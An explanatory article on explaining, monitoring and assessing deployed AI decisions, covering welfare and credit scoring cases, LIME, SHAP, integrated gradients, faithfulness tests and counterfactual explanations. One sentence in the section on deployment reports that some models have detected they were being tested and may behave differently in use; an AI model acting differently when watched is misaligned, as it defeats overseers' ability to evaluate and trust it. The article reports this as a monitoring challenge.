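# Explaining AI decisions, detecting anomalies and assessing impact in deployed systems

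## Three questions about a deployed AI decision

Courts, banks, hospitals and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets bail, a loan, extra care or a visit from an investigator. A deployed decision is an output of an AI system in real use that determines or influences what happens to someone or something. The people who run these systems, and the people affected by them, can ask three questions about such a decision. Why did the system produce this output? Is the case, or the output, unusual? And what did the decision change, compared with what would have happened under the alternative?

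Separate fields study these questions. Explainable AI deals with why a system made a decision. Engineers and statisticians who build alarms look for unusual cases and gradual change. Estimating what a decision changed is a problem of cause and effect, and its methods come mostly from medicine and economics. Answering one question can leave the other two unanswered, as happened at a welfare office in the Netherlands.

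### A welfare score in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for closer review. For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code and had the city run the journalists' tests on the real records, which privacy law kept them from seeing. The model used 15 facts about an applicant to calculate a risk score. An investigator reviewed anyone who scored above 0.56 and could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home.

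It was easy to establish why the model flagged a given applicant, because the City of Amsterdam had chosen a type of model that adds up visible contributions from its inputs. The city stated in the Dutch register of public algorithms that staff could see which data had led to a flag.

A flag was unusual by design. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries under the old manual process, and a flag on a rare case can be right, since the purpose was to find rare faults. A mismatch across the data as a whole was more troubling. The city had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Anyone who compared that share with the 7 per cent could have predicted too many flags, but not which flags would be mistaken.

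The city could explain its flags throughout the project, but assessing their effects was harder. In a trial that had no consequences for applicants, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged. The city then gave some training examples more weight and others less, which removed much of the bias against applicants with a migration background. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch nationals were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. Because the model had completely replaced the manual process during the pilot, nobody could tell how caseworkers would have treated the same people. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

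*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019) shows that a known rule can do harm on a larger scale. American health systems used a commercial score to choose patients for extra help. The score is easy to explain, since it predicts what a patient will cost. But people with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are, and at any given score Black patients were considerably sicker than White ones. Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

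### Scores, networks and agents

A scoring model takes facts about a case and returns a number, which the operator compares with a threshold. Take an invented lender that scores its applicants like this:

Score = 70 + (income − 40) − 0.5 × (debt ratio − 30) − 5 × missed payments, less 5 more if the debt ratio is above 40 and the applicant has missed a payment

Income is in thousands, and the debt ratio is the applicant's debts as a percentage of her income. The lender approves anyone who reaches 60. Ana has an income of 35, a debt ratio of 50 and one missed payment. She starts from 70 and loses 5 points for her income, 10 for her debts, 5 for the missed payment and 5 more for the combination of debts and missed payment. This leaves 45, so the lender refuses her. The last 5 points can't be assigned to the debts or the missed payment alone, because she loses them only when both are present.

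A person could have written that formula by hand. In machine learning, a program instead chooses the numbers by fitting them to past cases. A neural network is a machine-learning model built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, sometimes billions of them, until the network's outputs fit the examples. An engineer can inspect every weight without finding one that represents missed payments.

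A language model is a large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. An AI agent is a language model with tools attached. A program carries out the commands the model writes, such as looking up an account or sending a payment, then adds the results to the text and runs the model again. Ana's refusal took one sum, whereas an agent's refusal may come after dozens of steps.

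These questions are all harder to study in deployment than in testing. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that tests before release are mostly run in controlled settings, while live inputs keep changing. Many systems also give different outputs for the same input, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use. Occasionally, an input falls outside the task the system was built for. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also from NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple. Under their principles, a good system would indicate that it could not find a bird.

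Measuring outcomes is a separate problem. A loan may take years to go bad. If the lender turns Ana down, it will never learn whether she would have repaid, so its records can't show which refusals were wrong. People also act on the model's outputs. Loan officers may defer to a score or ignore it, applicants adjust what they put on the form, and the resulting decisions become training data for the next version of the model.

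The right explanation also depends on who is asking, and Phillips and colleagues conclude that no single explanation will suit everyone. According to the textbook chapter *Explainability*, debugging by developers is by far the most common use of explanation tools. A developer at Ana's lender might want to know whether the extra five-point penalty should apply after a single missed payment, and can understand a technical answer. The lender, as the operator, needs to know when a loan officer should override the score and whether this week's refusals look like last week's. Ana needs to know whether the lender had her facts right, what she could do to get a different decision and how to appeal. A regulator will care more about whether the formula wrongly turns away whole groups of people and whether the lender has checked for this, and may also have to enforce a legal right to an explanation.

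### Reading a model or explaining it afterwards

Ana's subtraction explains one decision, while the formula explains the whole model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, call these local and global explanations. Anyone who has the lender's formula can work out the local explanation for every applicant. For a neural network, a chart of how predicted risk varies with income, averaged over all applicants, does not explain the decision about Ana, and an explanation of that decision may not hold for the next applicant.

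The lender's formula is readable, meaning a person can work through it by hand. A large neural network is opaque, and anyone who wants its reasons has to construct an explanation afterwards, often by building a simpler model that imitates it. Such an explanation can sound convincing without being faithful, that is, without accurately reflecting what produced the output. Phillips and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from the accuracy of the decision itself. A lender can accurately describe how it reached a wrong refusal or give a false explanation for a correct one.

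Readable scores are much older than machine learning. In 1928 the Burgess model gave American offenders points for traits such as being a "ne'er do well" to predict parole violations, and in the 1970s the medical program MYCIN could list the hand-written rules that led to a diagnosis. Explaining opaque models became a research programme of its own in 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to fund methods for doing so. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has largely failed at its central ambition and that the effort should go into verifying outputs and into faithful technical analysis of models.

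Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for avoiding the problem altogether in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She would bar both kinds from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

She finds that complicated models are seldom much more accurate than simple ones when data come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and that needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm working on data from Broward County, Florida, produced a list of three rules with error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people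 aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. COMPAS also relies on a long questionnaire, so if clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

The rest concerns faithfulness. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so a simpler model used as an explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of them, a defendant cannot tell whether hers is one of those. A simpler model can also match the black box's outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin thinks this misled the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could have used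 race even if COMPAS did not.

Several replies have some force. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) treats local explanations as tools in their own right, which need not add up to a picture of the whole model. That seems correct, because an analyst can change one input, rerun an opaque model and truthfully report that the output flipped, without imitating the model. Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors' accounts of their own judgements often fail to match how they reached them, and that science relies on idealised models that are literally false. An approximate explanation may still help a clinician predict what a system will do and catch its errors, but this usefulness does not answer Rudin's point about faithfulness.

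A model's readability may be less useful than it seems. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested how well people understood models that predicted students' grades and house prices, and found no significant difference between readable and opaque models. Many people who were shown a decision tree assumed that the input at the top was the most important, whether or not it was.

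The most direct numerical challenge to Rudin comes from a recent paper, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026), which tests how much of a model can be rebuilt from its explanations alone. Selbæk and Hammer took the credit that SHAP, a popular explanation method, gives to each input, averaged it into one curve per input and added up the curves. Then they measured how well the result ranked new cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 13 real datasets, the black boxes averaged 0.917, a readable model made of one curve per input reached 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations reached 0.895. The readable model was therefore somewhat less accurate than the black boxes, and the explanations carried nearly as much information as the readable model did. Selbæk and Hammer think this is some evidence against Rudin's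 position but doesn't settle the matter.

The gap of 0.017 is small, and the comparison used fixed datasets, whereas Rudin argues that readable models help when analysts use them to find and fix problems in the data. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data, and the larger gains came from correcting the data. The rebuilt predictor is also limited because it adds up separate curves, so it cannot represent joint effects between inputs, such as the one that lost Ana her last five points.

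For a lender or a welfare office, a readable model looks like the right default. Rudin proposes a mild rule to enforce it, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can retrofit readability to a system already in use, so the rule helps less there. Rudin (2025) herself limits the case for readable models in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Whether a borrower repays is partly chance, so many different models predict it about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Chance plays no such part in whether a photograph shows a chair, and on problems of that kind, among which she counts language, enormous neural networks dominate. A short list of rules can't replace a language model, so a customer who wants to know why an AI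 agent refused her refund will have to rely on an explanation constructed afterwards.

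## Attributing a decision to its inputs

The most common explanations of opaque models are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. For Ana, the invented loan applicant, most of the attribution is simple arithmetic, but it also has to assign the remaining 5 points, which she lost for having both high debts and a missed payment. With a neural network, an analyst can't read even the simple shares directly from the model, and has to work them out by altering the inputs or measuring how steeply the output responds to them.

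### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). It rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. The analyst first divides the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document, patches of a picture or Ana's three facts. LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by removing pieces at random, and runs the model on each copy. Copies that stay close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation. If f is the original model and g the simple one, LIME looks for the g that minimises

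Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, D is the distance between a copy and the original case x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A complexity penalty keeps the list of pieces short.

In Ana's case, "removing" a fact can mean replacing it with its value in a baseline, the reference input against which the analyst computes the attribution. Suppose the baseline applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payment, and scores 70. Keeping or replacing each of the three facts gives eight combinations, all of which can be tried. If all eight count equally, the coefficients are −5 for income, −12.5 for debts and −7.5 for the missed payment. If each replaced fact cuts a copy's weight to a third, the coefficients for debts and the missed payment are −13.75 and −8.75. In a very narrow neighbourhood they approach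 −15 and −10, because each then includes the whole joint penalty. These differences come only from changing σ, since the lender's formula stays the same.

Real cases have too many combinations of inputs to try, so LIME samples them, and two runs can give different answers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty in the method. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, describe two more limits. If a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, a linear model may not describe it faithfully. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the picture is responsible for the label.

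### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to Ana, start with the baseline applicant, switch the facts to Ana's values one at a time and note how much the score moves at each switch. Three facts allow six orders. Switching the debts costs 10 points if the missed payment has not yet been switched and 15 if it has. Each happens in half of the orders, so debts get −12.5. The missed payment costs 5 or 10 in the same way and gets −7.5, while income always costs 5. The shares add up to −25, exactly the distance from 70 to Ana's 45. For any number of inputs n, the share of input i is

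φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S take their values from the case being explained. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into the method they named SHAP. They observed that LIME and five other techniques all explain an output as a base value plus one number per input. Among explanations of that form, they showed, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

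- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the shares add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets a share of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. When all eight combinations in Ana's case count equally, the fitted model starts from 71.25 and predicts 46.25 for her, not 45. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

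The uniqueness result assumes that v(S) has already been defined, so it doesn't by itself determine the attributions. A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the missing value has to be filled in. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known values. If Ana's income is missing, that means averaging over applicants who have her debts and her missed payment. Such averages are hard to estimate, so practical versions often draw the missing values from all applicants, as if the inputs were independent, or insert the mean.

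These choices can give different answers when inputs are correlated, and the three conditions don't determine which choice is right. Drawing values independently creates unrealistic combinations, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, for which the model's output may be meaningless. Averaging over similar applicants avoids this but can attribute the decision to a fact the model never uses. If postcodes predict incomes, learning Ana's postcode changes her expected score even though the lender's formula doesn't include postcodes. This would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the lender uses them.

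### Integrated gradients

For a neural network, a computer can take a shortcut by calculating the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. The slope alone is a poor measure of an input's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of the input.

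Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the case x and adds up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. The usual baseline for pictures is a black image. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations. An exact Shapley calculation is impractical even for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, because its 10,000 inputs can be ordered in far too many ways.

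Integrated gradients also satisfy what Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline. This requires an output without jumps, and the output of Ana's lender has one. Along the path to her case, the slopes yield −5, −10 and −5, a total of −20. That total omits the joint penalty, which takes effect at a single point on the path, where there is no slope to measure. The output of a model built from decision trees changes only in such jumps, so the method suits neural networks but not tree-based models.

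The two methods can disagree even when both apply. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, since it is the smaller one along the entire path. Shapley values give each input half, since the output rises only once both have been switched from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that choosing between these answers is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to that argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, and give four sets of axioms that do single out the method. Such proofs help users who already know which properties they need.

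### Choosing whom to compare Ana with

The baseline can matter more than the choice of method. The table gives Ana's Shapley values against three baseline applicants, all with a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments.

| Baseline income | Baseline score | Income | Debts | Missed payment | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | −5 | −12.5 | −7.5 | 45 |
| 60 | 90 | −25 | −12.5 | −7.5 | 45 |
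| 30 | 60 | +5 | −12.5 | −7.5 | 45 |

Raising the baseline income from 40 to 60 moves Ana's income from the least important reason to the most important. Lowering it to 30 makes her income count in her favour. Every row is correct, but each explains a different comparison. The first explains why Ana scored 45 rather than 70, and the second why she scored 45 rather than 90. Without the baseline, a reader cannot tell which comparison an attribution explains.

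American lenders face this choice because the law requires them to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for picking those reasons. It computes Shapley values against an approved reference profile and selects the inputs with the largest values. The researchers illustrated it with a very favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score, since a notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. One of the two example methods in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score.

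That restriction is sensible, but more than one baseline satisfies it. The applicant in the last row of the table has the 60 points that Ana's lender requires, and so does someone with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 50 and no missed payment. With that second person as the baseline, Ana's debts take no points off her score and her missed payment takes off 10. A lender could average over many applicants near the pass mark, or fix one profile in advance and publish it. Either would at least stop the lender from choosing the baseline after seeing which reasons it produces.

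Splitting a joint effect between inputs can also hide important reasons for a decision. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice that gives only two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

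*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributing decisions to groups of inputs. It proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed. For Ana, a grouped attribution could list the last 5 points as a joint effect of her debts and her missed payment. That would be closer to the formula than any split of those points between the two, but it would make the explanation longer.

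### Tests of faithfulness from 2018 to 2022

Early users often judged attributions by eye. For pictures, the result is a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels with the largest shares, and a map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when the weights are replaced. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

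The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses slopes in a late layer of the network, changed as layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes while working backward through the network, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random, as did a variant that combines it with GradCAM. The guided backpropagation maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative shares lost its resemblance to the original almost at once, but the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized. A person who looked only at the picture could therefore have mistaken the map of a randomized network for a real explanation.

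*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single object, any reasonable map will outline it, even if the network is poor. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to recognise one or the other. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the object that determined the label. This result weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but judging maps by eye is still unreliable, since both papers show that a map's appearance depends heavily on the image.

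Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how explanation methods contradict each other in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news sentences, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods worked on patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which work on patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad,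 which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, work on single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Part of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The slopes of Ana's formula are 5 points per missed payment, 1 per thousand of income and 0.5 per point of debt ratio, which puts her debts last. Her Shapley values against the baseline score of 70 put her debts first. Both rankings are correct, because a slope measures how sensitive the score is to an input, while a Shapley value measures how much of the gap between her score and the baseline the input accounts for. The COMPAS results fit this reading. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The reading doesn't explain why Kernel SHAP correlated at only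 0.2 to 0.4 with the other methods on the news sentences.

Data scientists in a study by Krishna and colleagues had no good way to tell which conflicts between explanations were harmless. In 86 per cent of responses to pairs of conflicting explanations, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no idea how to decide.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what SHAP and integrated gradients can reveal. The theorem covers every method that is both complete, in the sense above, and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get if its function stood alone. A user may want to infer from such an attribution how the model behaves near the case, for example whether a little more income would raise the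 score. The theorem shows that no rule for drawing that inference can guarantee better results than random guessing across all the models in a moderately rich class.

Two models can give an input the same attribution even when a small change in that input would move their scores in opposite directions. For example, two hypothetical lenders score applicants on income alone, and both give 65 points at an income of 35,000 and 70 at 40,000. The first lender's score rises steadily between those incomes, while the second's falls steadily to 63 at 37,000 and then climbs. With a baseline of 40,000, completeness requires an attribution of −5 for an income of 35,000 at both lenders, because the attribution depends only on the scores at the two end points. But earning another 1,000 would raise the applicant's score by one point at the first lender and lower it by one point at the second. Linearity extends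 this problem to models with many inputs.

The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, and it applies only if the class contains curves that bend in this way. Such classes include neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. The theorem also does not apply if a bank has forced its scores to rise with income, but then the bank knows the direction without any attribution. In experiments on eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods can also fail on average, not only in the worst case. They cite a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival, an inference that is invalid in general. They propose instead to define the question precisely and query the model many times. For example, a bank can learn how a higher income would change a score by changing the income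 and running the model again.

### Later work on criteria, practice and language models

Measuring faithfulness directly may not settle such conflicts, because the measures conflict too, as Shanklin and colleagues show. Sufficiency measures whether the model still reaches its output when only the named inputs remain. Comprehensiveness measures whether the output collapses when those inputs are removed. Infidelity measures how far the shares mispredict the change in the output when someone alters the inputs. For each pair of these criteria, there are cases in which they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

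An explanation can do well on one criterion for faithfulness and badly on another. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy does well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone would have led to a refusal. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because the applicant would still be refused without it. Shanklin and colleagues express eight criteria in a common form and conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model. This seems right. A lender that calls its explanations faithful gives little information unless it names the test, because it could have picked the criterion on which they do well.

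Practice still lags behind research. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, used by 70.6 per cent of respondents, who used 16 different techniques between them. Respondents chose methods mainly because they were easy to implement (52.9 per cent) or popular (47.1 per cent), and only 29.4 per cent cited rigorous research. Nearly a quarter either never evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 44.1 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 44.1 per cent said the methods had helped significantly, and another 32.4 per cent said they had helped moderately. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond.

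Stability is also a problem. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, added slight random noise to 30 records from a dataset on malnutrition in Madagascar and measured how much the explanations changed, on a scale where 1 means hardly at all. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. For a neural network, where SHAP, like LIME, has to rely on sampling, the order reversed: SHAP scored 0.694 and LIME 0.738. The dataset has only 253 records, so the exact figures matter less than the reversal, which suggests that neither method is generally more stable. People who control a model can also manipulate its attributions.

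For language models, the inputs are words or fragments of words. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared three methods on DistilBERT, a small language model, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients consistently picked out words such as "wonderful". SHAP's results varied from run to run. Attention rollout, which tracks how strongly the model links words across its layers, often highlighted punctuation. This is weak evidence for integrated gradients because the study covers one small model and one dataset, and Kancharla judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words looked plausible. The 2018 randomisation tests had called that kind of judgement into question.

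Some systems also use a language model to run SHAP or a similar attribution tool on another model and explain the results in plain words. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that play Crafter, a survival game, in 41 scenarios. An evaluator, also a language model, read each explanation and predicted what the game-playing model would do in altered situations, and the researchers checked the predictions by running that model. A plain dashboard of tool outputs led to correct predictions 20 per cent of the time. Explanations that language models wrote without any checking did so 14 to 18 per cent of the time, although they were rated almost perfect for fluency. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft didn't help, with 18 per cent of predictions correct.

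Testing each claim in the draft against the player did help. If the draft attributed a move to the lack of iron, for example, the system edited the game state, ran the player again, and dropped or rewrote the claim if it failed. This raised the score to 46 per cent, which means more than half of the predictions were still wrong. Each explanation also generates its own test questions, so an explanation that makes simple claims faces easier questions. Still, the gain came from querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended on theoretical grounds.

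### Finding leaks and spurious features

Defenders of attribution can reply that its best use is to show a developer that a model relies on something it shouldn't, rather than to certify a decision. One common fault is data leakage, where the training data contain a clue to the answer that will be absent once the model is in use. A hospital's patient numbers, for instance, may correlate with the diagnosis. Such a clue raises accuracy on test data from the same source, so ordinary testing misses the leak, but the clue would appear near the top of a list of attributions.

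Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that separated posts on Christianity from posts on atheism in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. It was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the model's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, not far above guessing. Choosing by test accuracy would have meant rejecting a better version, trained without many of these words, which scored 88.6 per cent on the held-back posts but 69 per cent on the web pages.

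People with no training in machine learning usually chose the better classifier after seeing explanations for a handful of posts. A cruder method that removed influential words one at a time also helped them, so the benefit wasn't entirely due to LIME. In a separate experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue before they saw explanations and 25 did afterwards, while the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. The students looked at the same pictures twice and there was no comparison group, so the second look may account for some of the change.

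Cases like the newsgroup posts are persuasive because the developer can test the attribution without having to believe it. Once she suspects the headers, she can delete them, retrain the model and try it on new pages. A reassuring attribution is much less useful, because the impossibility theorem also applies to the search for spurious features. A share near zero for race, or for the watermark on an X-ray, does not show that the model ignores it. An auditor has to change that input and check whether the output changes.

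## Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

Changing an input and rerunning the model can also produce a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. The explanation doesn't describe anything inside the model, so it works as well for a neural network as for a readable formula, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

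### Finding the smallest change

An income of a million would also have got Ana her loan, but telling her so would be useless. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for an input that stays close to the real case and still reaches the other output. They search for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x the original case, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original case. The program finds the best altered case x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, the search changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. It can get stuck, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

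The answer depends heavily on the choice of distance. Their suggestion is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how far people's values typically lie from the median. Dividing by it puts incomes and debt ratios on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which shortens the explanation.

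Wachter and colleagues showed why this matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the answer for one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a change that large added little to the distance. With the distance above, the same student needed only a higher exam score. For both Black students, the answer also included being white. The students could not use that as advice, but the researchers learned from it that the network's predictions depended on race.

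### What would have got Ana her loan

Ana has 45 points and needs 60. The lender's formula gives these results, with income in thousands:

| Change | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 50 | 1 | 45 |
| Lower debt ratio | 35 | 30 | 1 | 60 |
| Higher income | 50 | 50 | 1 | 60 |
| No missed payment and a higher income | 40 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Lower debt ratio and a higher income | 40 | 40 | 1 | 60 |
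| No missed payment | 35 | 50 | 0 | 55 |

Which change is smallest depends on the other applicants. If the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 25 for debt ratio, lowering the debt ratio to 30 has a distance of 0.8 and raising income to 50 has a distance of 1.5. If the deviations are instead 20 for income and 10 for debt ratio, the debt ratio change has a distance of 2 and the income change is smaller, at 0.75. If most applicants have no missed payments, that feature needs a different scale, because its median absolute deviation is zero.

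The last row of the table and the attribution in the previous section are both right, though they seem to conflict. Against the baseline applicant who scored 70, Ana's missed payment had a Shapley value of −7.5 and her income only −5, but a higher income alone would get her the loan and clearing the missed payment alone would not. The attribution measures what Ana lost because her income was 35 instead of the baseline's 40. A counterfactual can raise her income well past 40, but it can't reduce her missed payments below zero. If the lender sent Ana her two largest attributions, the debts and the missed payment, it would describe the gap correctly, but she might spend months disputing the missed payment and still be five points short.

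Several answers are usually more helpful than the nearest one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a tool called DiCE that searches for k alternatives at once by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The loss falls to zero once an alternative cᵢ is safely past the threshold, so it doesn't push the alternative any further. The diversity term rewards alternatives that differ from each other. For two alternatives a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Users can also set a permitted range for each input, or list which inputs may change.

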